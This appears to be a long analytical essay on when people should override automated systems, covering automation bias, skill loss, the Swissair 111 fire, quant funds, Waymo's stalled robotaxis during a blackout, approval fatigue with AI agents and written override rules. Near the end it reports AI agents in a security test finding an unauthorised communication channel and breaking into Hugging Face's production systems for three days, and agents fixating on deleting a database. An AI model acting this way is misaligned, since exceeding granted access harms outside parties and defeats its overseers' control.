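Participants' first answers were as accurate at the end as at the start, so their hearing was not the problem. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

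On the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so it disagreed with a person's first answer exactly when that answer was correct. Anyone who changed an answer to match the AI was therefore replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Yet deferring can be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds are 6 to 1 that the AI is right (0.96 × 0.20 against 0.04 × 0.80). Over ten cases, the doctor should expect about two disagreements. If the AI is always wrong, there will be about eight, and a 96% accurate AI would produce eight or more only about once in 5,500 sets of ten. A doctor who considers each case separately may defer every time, even though counting the disagreements would show that the AI had failed.

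### How automation erodes the skills oversight needs

To judge a machine's work, an overseer must still be able to do some of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens this ability. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called in 1983 an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

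*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster for tasks that require thought and accuracy than for physical ones. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Overseers depend mainly on the skills that fade faster, because they have to work out what is happening before they can act.

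There is still little evidence from people at work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the fall. Surveys are weaker evidence still. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that studies linking heavier AI use to poorer critical thinking at one point in time do not establish that anyone's skills declined.

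Lost skill also makes it harder to return to manual work. In the mathematical model of *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), adopting AI takes no effort, but giving it up means relearning what people have forgotten, which takes more effort the longer they have used it.

Loss of practice also raises the threshold for stepping in. If an insurer's claims handlers lose practice and make more mistakes, the overseer is right to be more hesitant about stopping the model, but only because the company has let its manual claims handling deteriorate.

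### Escalation of commitment

People may also see a fault clearly but carry on because they chose the failing course themselves. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) demonstrated this with 240 business students, who each played the financial vice-president of a company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All then read that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

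| Average given to the division chosen earlier | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had chosen it | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Somebody else had chosen it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Participants who had made the first choice themselves gave a struggling division almost $4 million more than a successful one. When somebody else had made that choice, the difference was only about $1 million. A participant might reasonably think that a struggling division needs more money, but that applies equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Staw concluded that people who had made the first choice were trying to justify it. The money was imaginary and the participants were students, so the experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how large it is in a real company.

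Who made the choice may explain the apparent contradiction between escalation, in which people cling to a failing choice, and algorithm aversion, in which they abandon a good one. Dietvorst's participants had no stake in the model whose errors they saw. A fund manager who designed a strategy and used it to raise money is more like Staw's vice-presidents who had picked the division. After the same run of losses, a newly hired risk officer could therefore be too quick to stop the strategy and its designer too slow.

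### Threat rigidity

Danger can have a similar effect on people who have nothing to justify. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed existing research and proposed that individuals, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control and fall back on what they have practised most.

The evidence for rigidity in individuals came largely from laboratory experiments. In some of these, people under stress stuck to a familiar way of solving a puzzle when an easier one was available. The evidence for organisations was more scattered and relied more on case studies. Staw and colleagues did not regard rigidity as always harmful, because a practised response works well against a familiar threat. It causes trouble when the situation has changed.

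Whether an overseer freezes under threat depends on their habits. Someone trained to let the model run will probably let it run, while someone used to intervening may intervene too soon. Renaissance's response in August 2007 fits only half of the theory, because Simons took charge but then departed from the firm's usual practice.

### Whether a faster descent could have saved Swissair 111

Dekker presents Swissair 111 as a case of people following rules after events had overtaken them. His account of the captain's insistence on checklists comes from a January 1999 newspaper article. He completed his paper two months before the Canadian investigators published their findings on 27 March 2003, a date given in *Swissair 111*, an article from the American pilots' union, ALPA.

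A faster descent would not have saved Swissair 111. The crew smelled something odd at cruising height, saw a little smoke and put it down to the air conditioning. About four minutes after the first smell, they made an urgency call and soon turned towards Halifax. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* concludes that they could not have landed there safely even if they had set out to do so when they made that call, because the fire was spreading too fast above the ceiling.

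*TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the investigators' timings for an ideal emergency descent. H. G. Bombardi, an airline pilot, reached a more hopeful conclusion in AeroSafety World (2009) after flying five diversions in a simulator. He started one at the point when the crew first noticed a smell and the other four about five minutes later, when the crew asked for Halifax. The table shows both sets of timings against the real flight's timeline.

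| Event | Time after the first smell |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnects, the first failure the pilots could see | 13 min 31 s |
| Crew declare an emergency | 14 min 4 s |
| Bombardi's four later diversions land | 14 min 17 s to 15 min 13 s |
| Flight recorders stop | 15 min 3 s |
| Investigators' ideal descent reaches the runway | 15 min 39 s |
| Bombardi's diversion from the first smell lands | About 16 min |
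| Aircraft hits the sea | 20 min 40 s |

Bombardi argued that the crew should have been able to land if they had known how serious the fire was. But every simulated landing came after the real aircraft's systems had begun to fail, and the simulator had no fire. Bombardi conceded that nobody can know how the fire would have affected the crew and the controls. The investigators' conclusion is therefore better supported than Bombardi's.

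They also explain the delay differently from Dekker. Nothing required a fire detector where the fire started, and the crew's decisions to prepare the cabin and dump fuel were consistent with not knowing about the fire. The rules also allowed the crew to hurry. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's full report, *In-Flight Fire Leading to Collision with Water*, Swissair left the decision to make an emergency descent to the crew's judgement. Its manual told crews to land at the nearest usable airport if smoke of unknown origin persisted. This crew thought they knew the origin, so their main failure was that they didn't notice the fire.

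The company's training nonetheless supports part of Dekker's argument. Pilots practised the checklist for unexplained smoke by turning a switch through three positions, each of which cut off some of the electrical and air systems, to see whether the smoke cleared. Instructors taught that cabin air takes about five minutes to change completely, so testing all three positions could take 15 minutes. This fire disabled the autopilot in less than 14. To save time in training, the simulator cleared the smoke as soon as pilots chose the first position. Pilots thus learned to expect the procedure to work quickly, and never practised for a fire that kept burning.

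A faster descent would also have failed on this flight, so in hindsight the harm M from waiting was close to zero. The crew could not have known that, so it does not make the slower descent the right choice. Pilots who smell smoke should act even when the probability of fire is low, because many aircraft fires leave more time than this one did, and landing early for a harmless smell does very little harm by comparison.

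### Two funds that kept to their models

Investors tell stories about people who patiently stuck with a model until it recovered. SMN, an Austrian firm that uses a computer model to follow price trends, kept to its model through a drawdown of 39% and recovered, which took a gain of 64% from the low point. Jupiter's absolute return fund, which uses a model to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, also kept to its approach, but it shrank from $16 billion to $1.3 billion.

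SMN's figure measures investment losses, whereas Jupiter's measures the size of the fund, which also falls when investors withdraw, so these results don't show that one model was sound and the other broken. Even a 20% loss would have left Jupiter with $12.8 billion, so most of the decline came from withdrawals. A manager can lose all their clients before a model recovers, even if waiting was the right decision.

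SMN's drawdown is also weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. If the fund's yearly volatility was 20%, for example, a loss of 39% is about two yearly volatilities. That is within the 5% limit on a normal drawdown for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is three yearly volatilities. For a strategy with a ratio of 1, the limit is 1.5, and the same loss would be a serious warning. Whether SMN's patience was wise therefore depends on how good its managers had reason to think the model was, which the fund's recovery doesn't show.

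Critics argued in 2026 that managers who keep to a model adjust its settings but leave failed assumptions alone. A trend follower, for instance, might start measuring trends over six months instead of twelve, without asking whether trends still last long enough to be worth following. Staw's results suggest that this is tempting because a new setting lets the manager respond to losses without admitting that the original idea was wrong. The new setting will also look good on past data, because the manager chose it after seeing which trades lost money.

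The criticism is plausible but hard to test, because firms rarely publish what they changed and managers of sound models adjust settings too. Replacing the assumption is also risky, because it in effect creates a new strategy with no track record. A manager who doubts an assumption can at least test it separately from the fund's profits, for example by checking whether trends have become shorter in markets the fund doesn't trade.

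### The case for never overriding

The strongest argument for banning overrides is that the people in charge cannot tell which interventions would help, even though some would. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and people who saw a model make mistakes lost confidence in it even when it beat them. Overseers also feel most certain that they must act during heavy losses, when fear is likely to affect their judgement. And a model's record shows the results of following all of its decisions, so if a manager skips the frightening trades, nobody knows what results to expect. On this view, an overseer should promise in advance never to intervene, because every bad month will seem to justify an exception.

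We can test this with the signal detection measures. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are broken, that stopping a sound model counts as a loss of 1, and that leaving a broken one running counts as a loss of 4. The table compares each of the three invented overseers from earlier with a rule of never stepping in.

| Overseer | Broken models stopped | Sound models stopped | Gain over never overriding |
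|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, c = 0 | 6.9 | 27.8 | −0.1 |
| d′ = 1, c = 0.5 (more reluctant) | 5.0 | 14.3 | +5.7 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 (better discrimination) | 8.4 | 14.3 | +19.4 |

An overseer with moderate discrimination and no particular reluctance to intervene does no better than the ban, but does better if they demand more evidence first. For an overseer whose discrimination is as poor as that of the people who judged used-car prices (d′ = 0.31), even the best degree of reluctance would gain less than 0.1 over the ban. The ban then gives up almost no benefit, and it prevents a great deal of harm if the overseer would otherwise intervene freely.

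The ban on overrides is much harder to defend when evidence of a problem doesn't come from results. If a data feed starts sending zeros, an overseer needs little skill to tell that something is wrong, and the model's past record was not built on false data. Few people who say "never override" would let the model trade on those zeros. The argument also doesn't cover a fund whose lenders may close it before the model recovers. A narrower rule against overriding because of disappointing results alone is sensible for overseers who have never shown they can tell a bad run from a broken model. Even this rule needs a limit, since sufficiently extreme results are strong evidence by themselves.

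### Fear of blame

Someone who has noticed a fault and trusts their own judgement may still hold back if following the machine protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied this in Kentucky, where judges could already hear a computed rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not demand money for the release of anyone rated low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

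After the recommendation was introduced, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Because the recommendation added no new information about the defendant, the rise suggests that judges did not use the tool only for information.

The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had previously ignored. To separate the effect of this requirement from that of the recommendation, Albright looked at defendants near the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Before the law, the jump in leniency at that boundary was about 80% as large as it was afterwards, which implies that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this,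 Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk line.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money when

P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention.

The left side is the judge's expected loss from being lenient, and the right side is the expected loss from demanding money. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct if released and a 40% chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money. If the judge's loss is 4 from blame and 1 from detention, the expected loss is 0.6 for leniency and 0.4 for money bail, so the judge demands money. If the judge can point to the state's recommendation and the loss from blame falls to 2, the expected loss for leniency falls to 0.3 and leniency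 becomes the better choice, even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

The same reasoning predicts that people will hesitate to override a machine when doing so would leave them solely to blame. The evidence for this prediction is anecdotal. Albright mentions that after a man released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that rates pupils' risk of suicide, wondered how anyone could let a child go home once it had rated that child high risk.

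The role of blame in the Kentucky results is also inferred, since nobody measured what the judges feared. They may have deferred to the legislature's authority, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Any protection from blame was not decisive either, because even after the law passed, judges required money bail from more than half of the people it directed them to release without it.

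## When the system stops and waits for a person

An automated system that needs a person to confirm a step stops there until someone answers. It can stall even when its overseers are alert and willing to act, because a single event can produce more requests than the people on duty can handle. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

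### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes ask a remote agent, who advises but does not drive, to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that the car waits until an agent answers, usually promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the check out of caution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

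The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted on behalf of itself and the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
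| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area of a fire, where a Waymo then blocks a fire crew |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold |
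| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

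The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings. But one stopped car can block everyone behind it, and stalled Waymos blocked city transit vehicles in at least seven incidents, once for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, while the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already proved unreliable in June 2025, when five calls achieved nothing until the mayor texted Waymo.

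The backlog of confirmations does not explain all the blockages. By Waymo's account, the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the backlog began. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. This could have cut some cars off from their remote agents. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking one another. Even if an agent answers the second car in a line, that car cannot move until the first one does.

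Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this view, since the service was not suspended until almost an hour after requests surged, and the suspension did not clear the cars already on the streets.

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised and said the surge had delayed its responses to both the hotline and the cars. The company agreed that it relied too much on emergency workers to move its vehicles. It would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote agents it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure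 seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

### A queue of 1,000 cars

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. A blackout then causes 1,000 cars to send one request each, spread evenly over ten minutes. The operators answer 200 in that time, which leaves 800 cars waiting. The last car waits 40 minutes, and the average wait is 20 minutes.

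The operators would have seemed more than enough the day before. If the fleet normally sends 200 requests an hour, ten operators are busy only 17% of the time, and the standard queueing formula gives about a one in 100,000 chance that all ten are busy when a request arrives. Even in the hour of the blackout, the 1,000 requests are fewer than the 1,200 the operators can handle, so an hourly report would show no shortage.

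The formula assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others'. In a blackout, all the cars send requests at once, much as a hailstorm brings the insurer dozens of similar claims. A company that wants to know its risk therefore has to plan for the largest number of requests one event could cause, not the average.

| Arrangement, with 1,000 cars affected | Waiting after ten minutes | Longest wait |
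|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, 30 seconds a request | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Twenty operators | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Five operators | 900 | 90 minutes |
| Ten operators, 10 seconds a request | 400 | 7 minutes |
| Ten operators, but only one car in five has to ask | None | No backlog |

Preventing a backlog by adding staff would be expensive, because it would take 50 operators, who would be busy 3% of the time on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests works better, because the cars' requests are all essentially the same and one person could answer them for the whole district.

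Waymo has since made similar changes. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so the cars have more context and request fewer confirmations. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the hearing, Waymo also described a new system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. In the hypothetical queue of 1,000 cars, if operators could identify 50 that were blocking emergency vehicles, those 50 would get almost immediate answers and the others would wait no more than a few minutes longer.

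However, better software can make the next backlog worse. Waymo said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. It plans staffing from expected mileage and the rate of requests by city and time of day. Requests per mile have fallen, and the company expects staffing to change accordingly. If a company halves its routine requests and then cuts its ten operators to five, a blackout that still triggers a request from every car will produce a 90-minute wait instead of a 40-minute one.

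The hypothetical queue is simpler than the real one. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could answer one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. If Waymo had that many agents on duty in December, something else must have prolonged the delays. Cars may have sent another request at each dark junction, or the answers may have taken longer. Waymo also assigns each request only to agents with the right training, and the agents had other cities to serve.

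### New rules, and more stalled cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can also now restrict a fleet's size or where it operates. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

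The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency workers, not to requests from the cars, so it does not prevent a backlog of confirmations. The reporting rules also have a gap. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must tell the DMV about each "immobilization", meaning a stop in a traffic lane that requires somebody to retrieve or drive the car. That definition would exclude more than 96% of the long stops in December, because those cars eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its figures and released December's voluntarily.

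The stricter hotline rules took effect on 1 July, three days before Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that manual overrides for emergency workers reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Kevin Mullin, a local congressman, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

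State regulators nonetheless allowed Waymo to expand in August, approving more service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and new service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). After the blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had argued that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). The queue supports their argument, because a larger fleet sends more requests at once in an emergency, even if each car rarely needs help.

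### What to do when nobody answers

Designers can choose what a system does if no answer arrives in time. The main options suit different situations.

| If nobody answers | Suitable when | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Delay does little harm and a mistake would be permanent | Software about to delete customer records | The stop itself causes harm, as in a traffic lane |
| Continue | Interruption would do more harm than a likely mistake | A ventilator keeps its current settings | A real fault goes uncorrected |
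| Act within tighter limits | A smaller or slower version of the action carries little risk | An insurer pays claims below $500 and holds the rest | Many small mistakes add up |
| Move to a safe state | The system can get there without help | A car parks at the kerb | Many systems need the same refuge at once |

Stopping can be riskier than it seems, because conditions keep changing after the system stops acting. A trading system that stops sending orders still holds shares whose price can fall, and a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle.

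Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should end up in when it cannot finish its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve to be called level 4, the level at which a car should need no human to fall back on.

How long to wait depends on what the answer is worth. Let q be the probability that going ahead without confirmation would cause an accident that a person would have prevented, C the cost of that accident, and W the cost of each minute of waiting. Waiting t minutes costs Wt and avoids an expected loss of qC, so it is worthwhile only if

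t < qC / W.

Suppose q is one in 1,000, C is 5,000 and W is 1. The car should then wait up to five minutes, so a ten-second check is worthwhile but a 40-minute one is harmful. If the car is blocking an ambulance and W rises to 50, the limit falls to six seconds. A designer can therefore keep the confirmation but give it a time limit, and shorten that limit when the car is in somebody's way.

The value of asking a person also depends on how reliable the answer is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. If agents would catch only half the errors in the example, the car should wait only half as long.

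When a system requests only confirmation, it makes sense for it to continue without waiting for a reply. Waymo told Markey that its cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve most requests before an agent answers. But at dark traffic lights, the cars waited. Waymo has since said that its updates will let them cross "more decisively" in a blackout.

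A car can also keep going when it should stop. On 11 November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three had entered one such zone near Burlingame that week. There is no evidence that the changes after the blackout caused this, but a company that responded to stalled cars only by making them readier to proceed would risk this kind of error.

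Instead of stopping completely, a system can continue under tighter limits. A car might cross a dark junction at walking pace but not enter a road with cones across it. The limits have to match the danger, because a car that drives slowly into a construction zone could still injure a worker.

For a car, moving to a safe state usually means pulling over. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often do this if they cannot reach a remote agent in time. The office points out that this works only if the car can get off the road without advice. It also works only if there is room, and a spot that is safe for one car may not be safe for many. The broadcaster KQED reported that on 4 July more than 30 Waymos became stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours.

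THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own AI models, published that September, which ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version that would guide development from 2027.

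Stopping to wait for a person is a sensible default for most office work. If a model cannot get permission to open a file, the report it was writing will be late, but somebody can finish it tomorrow. Stopping is less safe halfway through a task. A model that stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system may leave neither system usable. It should get the permissions it needs before it starts, or be able to undo what it has done.

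### Approving an AI agent's every step

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing code or sending emails, and many ask the user for permission along the way. Someone who supervises ten agents, each asking once every five minutes, receives 120 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, answering them takes the whole hour. With an eleventh agent, the queue would keep growing unless the person read the requests less carefully.

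People with too many approval requests can usually keep up by reading less carefully, so the overload may be harder to notice than stalled cars. The agents keep working and a person approves every action, but nothing shows that the person spent only two seconds on each.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that repetition alone makes people worse at reviewing agents' actions. They start well, he says, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares them to new hospital staff, who run to every alarm at first but respond less and less as the alarms keep proving false.

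The comparison is plausible, though it does not show how quickly people's attention to agents declines. A simple calculation also supports it. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A user who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will typically make one mistake per working week. Catching that one harmful request by reading every request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day. The user may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the time, or may come to trust the agent too much, which is automation bias.

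Users can review each request more carefully when an agent asks for approval less often. If the agent requests permission only for actions that nobody can undo, it might ask ten times a day. If the harmful action is among these requests, the user has to find one harmful request in 50, and can read each day's requests in five minutes. The agent can keep working on reversible steps while the user is asleep or in a meeting. One approval can also cover a whole plan, but the user may then approve steps they did not foresee.

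Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automatic safeguards limit what it can do, and a log records which person it was acting for. That person remains responsible even if they approved none of the steps. Hembree notes that Amazon sells agent services and would benefit if customers dropped the human checks that slow the agents down. The argument may still be right, but Amazon's interest is a reason to want better evidence for it.

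Brandwine also describes a way to avoid some requests. An agent told to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting it and building a new one. Amazon found that explaining why this would cause an outage steered agents towards safer methods much better than forbidding it. An agent that chooses a safer method has less need to ask, but an explanation doesn't block the deletion, so the agent may still choose it.

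Without approvals, the system keeps acting until the overseer stops it, which happens only if somebody notices a problem. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system, running in a security test, found an unauthorised way to communicate and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible. A log of every action would have helped the team reconstruct the breach, but only a limit on the agents' access or a timely interruption could have prevented the damage.

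## Rules for who may override, on what grounds and for how long

A company should write its rules for overriding a model before launch, while nobody is losing money or answering complaints. It needs to decide, in this order, which grounds justify an override, who decides, how large an override may be and how long it may last, what the overseer must record, and when somebody will review the result. For example, the company can't choose the right person to approve overrides until it knows whether the usual grounds will be a customer's documents or a fault in the software.

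### Meehl's broken leg

The clearest ground for an override is a decisive fact that the system does not take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, which makes the prediction worthless.

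The formula has no variable for broken legs, anyone can check whether the professor's leg is broken, and a broken leg almost settles whether the professor will go. Before the sociologist hears about the leg, the odds that the professor will go are 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 500 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out, the odds fall to 9 to 500, a probability of about 2%. If the sociologist had heard instead that the professor looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay at home, the odds would fall only to 9 to 2, or 82%, and the formula's prediction would stand.

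For the insurer, a "broken leg" (a decisive fact the model lacks) might be a police report showing that a customer had sold the car before the accident. A claims handler who has the report should refuse the claim even if the model approved it. A confirmed fault in a data feed, or a new law that changes what the insurer must pay for, can be grounds for overriding the model as a whole.

Recent losses are a much weaker ground for overriding a model. Sound models also lose, and the losses don't show which of the next decisions will be wrong. Three mistakes in 20 claims favoured "broken" by only about 3 to 1, which is evidence closer in strength to the professor's tiredness than to the broken leg. Poor results should count as a ground only when they pass a statistical limit that the company set in advance. A fund that lenders could close also needs a separate limit, based on the losses it can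 survive. If it crosses that limit, it should reduce its positions but keep using the model's forecasts.

### Too many broken legs

The usual objection to allowing overrides in exceptional cases is that people find too many exceptions. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who may freely override a formula do so too often, and that their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The weaker bail judges did something similar when they treated a missing telephone number as a serious warning.

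Even a small tendency to see false exceptions can cancel the benefit of spotting real ones. Suppose the insurer's model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, ten of them because its data lack a decisive fact. A handler spots all ten, but also finds "exceptions" in 50 other claims, 48 of which the model had right. The handler corrects 12 mistakes and makes 48 new ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 8.6%. With about 11 false exceptions instead of 50, the error rate would have stayed at about 5%.

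People may not notice this, because they believe humans are good at detecting exceptions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants in earlier studies thought humans were better than algorithms at this, but worse at weighing information consistently.

A written list of grounds for override helps only if each ground is narrow. "Unusual circumstances" could justify almost any override, so a ground should name a specific fact, such as "a document shows that the customer did not own the car." The insurer can test a proposed ground on old claims by checking how often the model was wrong when that fact was present. A fact common enough to test thoroughly probably belongs in the model, so the list should cover facts that are too rare or too new for the model to learn.

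### Naming who decides

An overseer with good grounds to override a system also needs the authority to do it. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, a British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

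The choice of who may override also affects which error is more likely. Staw's experiment suggests that people tend to stick with what they chose themselves, so a company can ask the model's designer for evidence but give the decision to somebody else. The company also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, so that someone can decide when the named person is unavailable.

Requiring two people to agree on an override reduces premature overrides but increases failures to step in. If each of two overseers would stop 20% of sound models and 80% of broken ones, and they judge independently, requiring both to agree lowers the share of sound models stopped from 20% to 4% but raises the share of broken models left running from 20% to 36%.

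| Rule | Sound models stopped | Broken models left running |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 4% | 36% |
| Either may act alone | 36% | 4% |

Two colleagues who see the same alarming chart will not judge independently, so the real differences will be smaller. A company can still use both rules by letting either person pause the model for a few hours but requiring both to agree to a long suspension.

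### Lohmann's escape clause

Economists have studied a similar choice between commitment and flexibility. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to create some inflation to raise employment. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A strict rule against inflation removes the temptation but also prevents the government from responding to a severe recession.

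In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. Overruling the banker is worth the penalty only if an economic shock is large enough, so the public can rely on the banker's policy when shocks are small. In Lohmann's model, the banker foresees this and gives way just enough in a crisis that the government never has to overrule the banker.

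A simplified version shows how the cost selects the large shocks. Let θ be the size of the shock, and suppose that keeping to the rule causes a loss of θ², while breaking it avoids that loss but costs k. Breaking the rule is worthwhile when

θ² > k, or |θ| > √k.

If shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the government breaks the rule 32% of the time when the cost is 1, about 5% when it is 4, and 0.3% when it is 9.

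An investment fund is in a similar position if its investors chose it because it promised to follow a model. Most pipelines don't depend on anyone's expectations in this way, but a fixed cost of overriding can still help by offsetting the overseer's tendency to overreact.

### How much trouble an approval should be

An approval requirement is a fixed cost. The overseer has to write a case, find a senior colleague and answer questions. If this costs the overseer K, measured in the same units as F and M, stepping in has an expected cost of (1 − p)F + K, and the intervention threshold becomes

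p > (F + K) / (F + M).

| Cost of getting approval (K) | Threshold when F = 1 and M = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 100% |

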